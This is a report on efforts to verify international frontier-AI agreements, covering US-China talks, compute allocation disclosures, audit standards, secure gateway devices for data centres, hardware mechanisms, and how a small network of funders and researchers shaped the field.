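Fist and colleagues proposed that, if pacing became necessary, the first step would be to define the point at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, the government would give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They warned that this would be impossible without preparation.

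One of the plan's seven areas is verification, which aims to speed up technology that would "enable agreements between mutually distrustful parties". The others are transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. IFP wanted to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while keeping international cooperation possible. A larger lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but it might also work against verification by convincing Chinese officials that an agreement to slow down would keep their country in second place.

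Saif Khan and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the plan, had both done earlier research that helped lead to the new demand. Khan had studied the chip supply chain at CSET and co-written the 2020 report. Fist had written *Secure, Governable Chips* with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers.

Fist and colleagues also pointed to two bills that would give the US government more information about American AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover some models that a company never releases. Neither bill would let another country check what the developers reported.

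### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, but did not formalize it. After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that the two sides had established the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system at the White House later that month.

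China and the US held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gave the dialogue a working channel and senior leaders on both sides. It also put AI safety alongside tariffs, with economic officials in charge instead of arms control specialists.

An alert system requires much less of a state than verification does. A government decides whether to report an incident and what to say about it, without any inspection by the other side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the system would require only an acceptance that both countries were vulnerable, not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. Earlier direct lines were not always reliable. In 1999,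 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet again by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. None of this would let one side check what the other was doing. Shared test methods would still be useful to a later agreement, because states can't compare the results of tests they run differently.

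Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control and prevent security risks, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

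VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have not settled which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

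The first reported US-China understanding on the use of AI since the talks began concerns military AI, one of the subjects that Harack and colleagues found hardest to verify. Inspectors could count every chip in a country without learning whether officers decided on a strike themselves or merely accepted a machine's recommendation.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report of 21 November, said that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, which would meet the November deadline. It also said that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times, in person and online. The confirmed date shows that preparations were well advanced, but it doesn't prove that the officials met or discussed verification.

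The subject would have been difficult to raise. In September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the outputs of American models, which China denied. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in foreign data centres. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification, intent, access and security among the concerns that make any discussion of AI safety between the two governments fragile.

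### Standards for auditors

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2020 report and two of the long reports of 2025, formally launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He explained in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that AVERI would develop standards for audits of frontier AI companies and promote policies that encouraged such audits. AVERI would not do the audits itself, and Brundage expected accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do them.

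Brundage and more than 30 others proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in a paper published with the launch. At level 1, outsiders do some testing with limited access, much as they do for AI companies today. Level 4 is "treaty grade", meaning the evidence would be good enough for an international agreement. The scale includes both company audits and treaty verification, which is a reason to expect that experience with audits will help with verification.

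Companies and governments have different reasons to submit to an audit, though. Brundage thought that business customers might demand audits before buying AI, that insurers might require them before issuing a policy, and that investors might want protection against hidden risks. A government that trains a model for its intelligence service doesn't need any of these groups, so moving from level 1 to level 4 would take a political decision as well as better methods. Qualified auditors are also scarce, because the companies they would audit can offer them much higher pay. Brundage suggested mixed teams of auditors, computer security testers, safety researchers and academics.

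### Disclosing how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a more specific kind of audit in November. Its verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) would show how much of a company's compute goes to improving AI and how much to other work. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for pacing would need these disclosures, short of switching off the chips.

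Suppose a government told companies to wait six months before using a new model in their own research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running that model, that the company was not sending research work through the service it sells to customers, and that it had no chips the auditor didn't know about. If a rule required only safety monitoring, the auditor would still have to check for hidden chips, because a company could switch off the monitoring on them. Lifland divides the auditor's job into confirming that the visible compute did what the company claims and confirming that there is no hidden compute.

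Lifland also argued that delaying large training runs would not be enough. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a company could use all of them at once when its next run was approved, which might cause a sudden jump in capability. Others might also steal the algorithms during the delay. Limiting the compute used for research would slow these discoveries. He had only medium confidence in his arguments.

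Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the disclosures would work:

1. The company logs all its computing in a database. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model and how much text passed through it, and usually keeps a transcript unless the customer has a contract that forbids storage.
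2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems then sort the work into research that improves capabilities and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. Larger projects are more likely to be in the sample.
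4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training, 7 per cent is idle, and misuse checks and other research take 4 per cent each. Under a pacing rule, the share for capabilities research might fall to 20 per cent and the share for customers might rise to 51 per cent. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them, which might make the rule easier to accept than a ban on training. IFP preferred a similar reallocation.

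Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Among their biggest worries are that companies would use outside compute or class capabilities research as something else. Many cases are hard to classify, and staff could exploit them without telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties. IFP, by contrast, favoured voluntary publication of most information about automated research and wanted legal requirements to focus on risk management.

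Dean and Larsen claim that, with extra auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat. They base this figure on argument, not a trial. If it refers to a share of all the company's compute, a large company could still hide a lot of computing. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 30 million chip-days in a month, and 6 per cent of that is 1.8 million, enough for six training runs of 10²⁵ operations. Under a 20 per cent limit on capabilities research, the true share could be 26 per cent. That would still be far below two-thirds, so the method looks better suited to showing that a whole company has slowed down than to ruling out one forbidden run.

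The method is weaker between states. The company writes the log, and the auditor relies partly on laws that punish false entries and on employees who might object to them. In a secret state project, the government that should punish a false entry may have ordered it. Lifland's second task, finding hidden compute, also means searching a whole country.

### Recomputing a sample and trusting a secure chip

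Amodo Design works on a method that needs less trust in the operator's records. The method reruns a sample of a declared workload and compares the results with those the operator reported. Shavit's 2023 scheme and the compute accounting described by Scher and Thiergart both relied on this idea.

Sampling reduces the amount of work that inspectors must recompute. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks give an inspector a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of how much work the data centre did. But recomputation can only test work that the operator has declared, so inspectors need some other way to know that the records are complete.

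The company Lucid Computing relies on software in a chip's secure enclave. Recent Nvidia chips already have such enclaves, so the software could reach existing data centres much sooner than a newly designed chip. But the software is only as reliable as the chip it runs on, and the MIRI, Oxford and RAND reports expressed doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. These doubts matter less to a customer who wants to know where a cloud company keeps its data than to a government that suspects a rival of building a forbidden model.

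### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

At a machine learning conference in Seoul, Cankaya and colleagues presented a way to make the records complete. Building on the network taps and recording devices in the 2025 reports, they designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a group of AI chips and the outside world. If every link passes through such a device, the operator can't send out the results of secret work without leaving a record.

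Traffic would pass through the device as follows:

1. The device sits at a point inside the building where the traffic is no longer encrypted.
2. It overwrites the parts of each message that computers normally fill in freely, such as certain identifying numbers, because an operator could hide a code in them. Both sides supply the random replacements. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so that neither side controls the result.
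3. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could also carry a code.
4. It computes a hash of the content and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side.
5. The inspecting side later picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.

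Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends but can't change it. This avoids a serious problem with FlexHEGs and other shared chips. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a survey published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026 found no single technique that could assure both sides that a capable adversary hadn't tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

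The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's own answers. Models generate words partly at random, and the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches when they repeat the work. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word) without exceeding that tolerance. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. These figures assume that every chip is busy and that the attacker controls all the outputs, but the leak is far too large for an agreement between rivals.

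Other leaks are tiny in comparison. An operator could cut off some answers at chosen points and blame faulty hardware. At normal failure rates, this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model that way would take millions of years.

Cankaya and colleagues think engineers could close most of the large gap by making the calculations exactly repeatable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that does this for a leading model with apparently little loss of speed. The operator would also have to log every setting, and inspectors would need identical hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

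Even a perfect gateway would not stop secret computing. A state could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building. Some valuable results are also very small, such as the one-bit answer to a yes-or-no question about a weapon design. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want further checks on the traffic between chips and on how much work the chips do. They leave data entering the building unrestricted and assume guards and cameras can rule out hidden radios or signals along the power lines.

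Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. Harack and colleagues similarly estimate several months for simple recording devices. Nobody had tested the complete design on hardware when the paper appeared. A simulation processed about 39 million bits a second, whereas a common type of data centre link carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues point out that commercial systems already do similar tasks at close to the link's speed.

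### Two surveys of the methods

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements by dividing compliance into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping track of new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals focus most on the first problem, and two of them contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

That omission matters because smaller sites look increasingly ordinary.

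| Size of site, in H100s | Power | Cooling | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to equipment on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

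A strict treaty makes the search harder. The draft treaty MIRI published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the size in the worked example. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in 29 days, in a building that a satellite analyst would have no reason to notice. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. A run that large would take 100,000 H100s 290 days and be much harder to conceal.

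The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one study of satellite images, in which a program recognized every data centre above that size and missed the only four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also make its data centres harder to find by disguising the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state deliberately concealed them.

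They were more confident about the first two problems, because inspectors could shut down a suspicious data centre and governments could stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips. But they assumed that these measures were already working. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the central difficulty in an agreement between the two countries.

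Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated the 20 hardware mechanisms in his catalogue by readiness. He found that the ones most needed for a treaty were the least mature, including cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and meters that count a chip's operations. The most mature methods mostly work where the operator cooperates. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used. Software had recognized AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

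On-chip meters involve the same trade-off. Engineers could cheaply adapt the counters in existing H100s, but manufacturers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Thousands of small security blocks spread across a new chip would provide redundancy and take up less than 1 per cent of its area, but each would be physically exposed. A FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but the whole system depends on it.

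Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, the features would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. He thinks a few companies' control of chip production, which is the main reason governments can impose the features, could end on a similar timescale. The AI Futures Project wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible, so it can't wait for new chips.

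Ansari based his ratings on published descriptions and did not test the devices. He also suggests that, as with nuclear inspections, it might be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors would find, which would be easier to achieve than a chip nobody can break.

### A paper with Chinese co-authors

Nearly all the major work on verification had come from Britain and North America. On 24 November, three days before the date set for the second round of official talks, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which was written for both countries and drew on lessons from past cooperation. Several of its 12 authors were Chinese, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. Its authors also included José Jaime Villalobos, who had worked on the 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization.

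Shih and colleagues first explore what the two countries could and could not achieve by cooperating on verification. They then examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The agreement on military decisions lacks this step. "Humans should always be involved" can't be verified until both sides agree on what involvement means and what evidence would show it.

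They also discuss three approaches, which they treat as complementary:

- *Oversight-based verification*, a name that best fits audits and inspections, in which people examine what a developer has done.
- *Proof-based verification*, which would cover technical evidence about a computation, such as the hashes and recomputation in the design by Cankaya and colleagues.
- *Infrastructure-based verification*, which points to the chips, networks and data centres on which AI runs.

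The division resembles earlier ones, such as the 2024 work in which Wasil and colleagues separated access by inspectors from hardware mechanisms. The main difference is that their first category, national technical means such as satellites and intelligence, has no obvious place among the three approaches. It makes sense for a paper meant to support dialogue to focus on checks that both countries would accept openly, since neither is likely to discuss its spying with the other. But satellites and intelligence are the main ways to look for hidden data centres, so a system built only on the three approaches would probably be weakest at finding them.

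Shih and colleagues also consider how the United States and China could develop verification technology that both would trust. Earlier funders had mostly paid Western teams and hoped that others would accept the result. If Chinese engineers helped design a device and test its security from the beginning, their government would have more reason to believe it had no backdoor. American export controls might make such work difficult.

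According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, more testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The people who wrote it do not speak for their governments. The paper still goes further than the statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024, which asked governments to support research on verification but did not compare methods.

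### Who the new money was for

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Kahn lists Coefficient Giving among its funders, with Halcyon Futures, Fathom, three other organizations and two individual donors. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies also gave money. One of the organizations, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and would benefit from reliable audits. The range of funders is broader than for most earlier grants, although it again includes Coefficient Giving. The money supports all of AVERI's work, and only the highest of the four assurance levels concerns agreements between states.

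METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, obtained far more, with commitments of about $71 million. Under a treaty that limited capabilities, its tests would help inspectors examine declared models, but they would not help find undeclared data centres. New money also came through Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind. Neither METR's commitments nor Project Tailwind can be counted as funding for verifying agreements between states without a breakdown by purpose.

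The $4.1 million FlexHEG round of 2024 therefore remains a clearer case of funding for devices that rival governments might share than any of these larger sums. IFP wanted the American government to speed up the development of verification technology, and a public programme could quickly exceed what philanthropists had spent. It would also let one of the future parties to an agreement control the design of equipment that the other party would have to be persuaded to trust.

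## Whether the narrow base of groups and funders shaped the questions

A few groups and donors produced and funded the research on verification, and many of the people in them knew each other. That doesn't prove they decided which questions the field studied. Researchers might have concentrated on AI chips because chips are easy to count, or because American officials wanted to stop smuggling, in which case they might have written much the same papers with other funding. Testing whether the groups and donors influenced the questions requires first establishing what researchers studied and what they neglected.

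### What eleven works cover

The table classifies eleven of the best-known works. "Deployment" means running a finished model. The last column is based on employers because title pages show where people work, not where they come from.

| Work | What inspectors would check | Training or deployment | States | Enforcement and law | Authors at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | Companies' claims, partly through compute | Both | None in particular | Little | No |
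| Ho and colleagues (2023) | National rules, possibly data centres | Left open | All | No body with power to enforce | No |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | National regulators, with a possible chip register | Mostly training | Countries with AI industries first | Licences and trade bans | No |
| Shavit (2023) | Compute | Training | Any | Little | No |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Mostly compute | Training | Any | Left to later work | No |
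| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Mostly compute | Mostly training | United States and China | Left out | No |
| Petrie and colleagues; Aarne and Petrie (2025) | Compute | Both | Rival blocs | Enforcement by the chip | No |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Mostly compute | Both | Any, especially rivals | Verification only | No |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Mostly compute | Both, on a large scale | Any, especially rivals | Left out | No |
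| Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) | Compute | Mostly training | All | Enforcement | No |
| Shih and colleagues (2026) | Developers, computations and infrastructure | Frontier AI in general | United States and China | Not among its three approaches | Yes |

All eleven works give compute some role, and seven propose mainly checking compute. Training gets plenty of attention, but deployment gets less, and several authors were aware of this. Wasil and colleagues gave examples of deployment commitments states might want, such as keeping AI out of nuclear systems, but left how to check them to later work. Scher and Thiergart considered inspectors' ability to monitor every running copy of a model critical to many agreements. Their most promising idea was to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues thought only two of their six layers, on-chip features and network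 taps, might work for small deployments of a frontier model.

Only three of the works deal with enforcement at any length. Baker and colleagues left it out, and they didn't discuss which organizations should do the checking. Scher and Thiergart left out both enforcement and the sharing of AI's benefits.

Countries without large AI companies may care about those benefits more than anything else in an agreement. Baker and colleagues mention, only as examples, promises to share a particular model with other countries or to share the best one. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the answers a foreign customer receives come from the promised model and that the developer isn't keeping a better one for itself. They could use much the same tools as for a safety rule.

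*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) has begun to fill one of the legal gaps by examining what a treaty should aim for and how states might leave it. Its closest precedent is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. That notice period may not suit AI, because a state could spend it preparing data and code, then finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s about a month after leaving.

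### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for this pattern, and each would have left different traces.

| Explanation | What the dates and grants would show if it were true |
|---|---|
| Funders' preferences | Work on chips would follow the donors' calls, and groups without their money would study other things |
| A shared network of authors | The same ideas would pass from paper to paper through the same people, whoever paid |
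| Physical advantages of compute | Outsiders would also choose chips, and interest would weaken as chips became a poorer guide to what AI can do |
| Demand from export control | Interest would grow after the American controls of October 2022 and would favour what an export officer needs |

More than one of these can be true, since the reason for choosing chips need not be the reason for neglecting law.

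### Funders' preferences

Researchers published ideas for hardware checks before funders offered money to build them, so the funders' calls can't have been the origin of those ideas. Brundage and colleagues recommended security features for AI chips in 2020. Shavit published his design in March 2023 and thanked 20 people but no funder. Reports from CNAS and RAND followed in January 2024, and the IAPS study of location checks in April. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its FlexHEG funding round in the second half of that year, and Longview's call came in 2025.

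Earlier grants are harder to rule out as an influence. Open Philanthropy had supported GovAI and CSET for years, and in September 2022, six months before Shavit's paper, it paid for a workshop on compute. But the recipients could choose what to study with nearly all of that money, and could have spent it on treaty law. If the donors influenced the questions at this stage, they did so mainly by choosing whom to support.

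MIRI doesn't fit this explanation well. Its Technical Governance Team has published steadily on verification, yet the grant records for 2023 to 2025 described earlier show no grants to it. MIRI's research agenda suggests that its questions come from its policy goal instead. The agenda describes four possible futures: a worldwide halt to frontier AI, an American national project, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. MIRI prefers the first and wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning everything they would need to halt AI development if they chose to. That requires knowing where the chips are, so a group with this goal would need to study the question whoever funded it.

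In the same agenda, MIRI calls for legal and institutional work as well as technical work, so it had noticed the gap shown in the table. It expected to make progress on only a small part of the agenda and invited others to take up the rest.

The donors' influence is much easier to see from 2024, when they decided which ideas would become prototypes and chose devices. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes and interviews would have been quicker to introduce than devices. Shavit also suggested in 2023 that willing companies let nonprofits and officials practise inspecting chips in their data centres, but neither the FlexHEG round nor Longview's call offered money for such a trial.

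This may have an innocent explanation. A philanthropist can fund a prototype, but a trial inspection of a data centre needs the agreement of a company or a government. Even so, donors could have paid people to design the trial and look for a willing company.

The best evidence would be the applications that the donors turned down. These would show whether the donors narrowed the field by rejecting lawyers and former inspectors, or whether no such people applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the FlexHEG grants lists only the successful applicants.

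### A shared network of authors

Baker and colleagues say they began their search for sources with papers they knew from their own earlier work, including the 2020 report and Baker's study of nuclear inspections. They then followed citations, ran searches and asked the 18 experts they interviewed for suggestions. This is a normal way to review a young subject, but it tends to lead back to the papers it started from.

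The same works and people also recur in reference lists and acknowledgements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is one of the few works that look beyond compute, but it still cites Baker and colleagues, the IAPS study of location checks and an article on cutting off China's access to advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who write about hidden chips, cite all three as well. The people Shavit thanked in 2023 include Brundage, Shahar Avin, Helen Toner, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and Baker, all of whom have written other works on compute or verification.

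*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses the standard definition of an epistemic community, whose members also need "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". The paper notes that some scholars doubted whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to do what an earlier community had done for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It takes a more favourable view of AI researchers in general, who it says had access to senior decision-makers and were fairly united in wanting companies and governments to take AI's military and social effects seriously.

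Verification researchers now have that access too, but they agree more on method than on purpose. MIRI wants to be able to halt frontier AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says that an agreement to limit AI development would be "highly beneficial overall", but Fist and colleagues at IFP weren't sure that even slowing down would do more good than harm. All of them would still begin by finding out who has the chips and how they are being used.

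Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how people interested in AI safety recruit newcomers and produce knowledge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the best-known study of the surrounding community. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one epistemic community. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their ideas in circulation.

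Drawing on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that the close networks and shared vocabulary that give the community influence may also produce a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes. Because members rely heavily on trust and reputation, outsiders can find it hard to check their claims. The paper proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work and disclose attempts to break it.

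Ahmed and colleagues did not study verification separately. The field has some protection against monoculture because outsiders can test its devices, but that protection is weaker for choices that no experiment can test, such as whether to leave out enforcement. Researchers who all start from the same reports are likely to keep those reports' limits, because each new paper can cite the last one to justify the same scope.

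### The physical advantages of compute

If chips are simply the best thing to count, people from outside the network should choose them too, and some have. An essay on arms control in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, treats a limit on training compute as the most straightforward to verify. Ansari, a computer engineer, criticized policy researchers for ignoring engineering, then built his own catalogue around compute. Neither example clearly shows an independent choice, because anyone who takes up the subject now encounters the existing literature first.

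Lawmakers also chose compute as a basis for regulation. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order used similar thresholds. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that companies reported themselves. The American order is weak evidence that lawmakers chose compute independently, because RAND helped to draft it.

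The physical argument is also narrower than it first appears. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a 1987 nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors could measure the very thing the treaty prohibited.

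Nothing comparable exists for AI. Inspectors can learn how large a model a state could train by counting its chips, and how much compute a training run used by checking its records. Neither shows whether the model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept this, and say someone still has to work out which technical rules would achieve what governments want. Compute is easier to measure than the alternatives, but it is a less direct sign of danger than neutrons are of a warhead.

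Researchers' interests have also begun to widen as the advantages of compute weaken. In 2026 they wrote about limits on research itself and about how a company divides its compute between research and customers. That fits the physical explanation, because better algorithms make the total amount of compute less informative. But physical advantages can't explain why so few works discuss enforcement or law, since legal work such as drafting a withdrawal clause doesn't depend on the properties of chips.

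### Demand from export control

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Five months later, Shavit cited those controls in a paper as an argument for verification. He thought governments restricted chips partly because they couldn't tell harmless uses from harmful ones. If the United States and China agreed on permitted uses and could check them, they might avoid or reverse such restrictions, and chipmakers might return to markets they had lost. Later researchers in Washington mostly presented verification as a way to enforce export controls instead.

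The field's interest in chips predates the October 2022 export controls, since the 2020 report and CSET's research on the supply chain came first. But the controls may have influenced which hardware checks advanced. Export officers care more about where a chip is than about what it computed. Location checks became a priority for Longview and reached Congress, while workload attestation, which a treaty would need more, did neither.

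The demand was real, because the controls depended on information that officials didn't have. Ansari notes that the controls rely on someone being able to confirm how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries. The controls provide no way to do either.

Some researchers now treat export control as a way to test checks for a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sorts the possible checks by whether they establish where a chip ends up, who uses it, or what it is used for. It suggests testing them in export control before relying on them in a wider agreement. But these tests would reveal little about how well the checks work against a government, which, unlike a smuggler, can order a chip factory to change its design or a data centre to falsify its records.

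### Measuring concentration

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers a neighbouring subject, but its method is better than the list of familiar names that arguments about a small circle of donors often rest on. It takes 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, and traces every evaluation they cite to the organization that did it and to that organization's funders. Developers did 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among the outside evaluators' funders, and developers funded some of the organizations that helped evaluate them.

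Some repetition would occur even if donors picked recipients at random, but the concentration in the study was significantly greater than chance would produce. The result covers only the funding that organizations disclose.

A simpler measure for the grants on verification is the sum of the squares of each donor's share, which economists often use for markets. The result is 1 if one donor pays for everything and 0.1 if ten donors pay equal amounts. The FlexHEG round, which had three donors, comes to about 0.50, the same as if two donors had each paid half. The documented grants to the five research groups from 2023 to 2025 come to about 0.96, because Open Philanthropy gave nearly all the money. Most of those records come from Open Philanthropy itself or Good Ventures, however, and probably exaggerate Open Philanthropy's share.

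The funding with the fewest conditions therefore came from the most concentrated source, while funding for specified devices came from a slightly wider group. This is a reason not to treat concentration as a measure of control, since a single donor who gives general support may leave researchers freer than three donors who agree on what they want built.

To test whether money shaped the questions, one could code the subjects of a large set of papers as in the table above, record who had supported each author beforehand, and then reassign the funders at random many times. The case for the funders' influence would be much stronger if papers with the same funder had more in common than papers matched at random, and if the shared subjects appeared only after the grants. Eleven works are too few for this test. The 49 proposals that the Institute for Law and AI collected would be a better start,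 though they cover institutions more than devices.

### Why independent Chinese groups are few

Until November 2026, the major works on verification had no authors at Chinese institutions, although China would have to join almost any agreement they described. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, attributes the shortage of independent Chinese work on AI safety mainly to money and the laws that govern it, not to a lack of concern.

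China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count. But the Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Most donations go to causes the state already approves of. In 2023, health received 37 per cent of donations and education 25 per cent.

Chinese charities also received far less money than American ones in 2023, about $21 billion compared with $557 billion. *ChinaTalk* estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, which would be 1 to 3 per cent of the Chinese total. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese money, whereas individuals gave 67 per cent of the American money. A company that depends on officials for licences and contracts has little reason to pay for research that might embarrass those officials.

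Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits had once received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad. In the years after the law, they came to receive about the same share from within China.

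The state has therefore taken the lead. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese work on frontier safety, but it also develops its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes started in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own.

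This account weakens one version of the case against Western funders. To fund a verification group in Beijing, Coefficient Giving would have needed a structure that the Chinese authorities accepted. Western donors did make some choices of their own, such as barring Chinese companies from the FlexHEG round, but lifting that bar would not have created an independent Chinese field.

Chinese verification research will probably come from universities and state-backed bodies, so outsiders may trust its findings less. But Chinese officials, who would have to accept inspections, may trust those findings more than anything from a foreign nonprofit.

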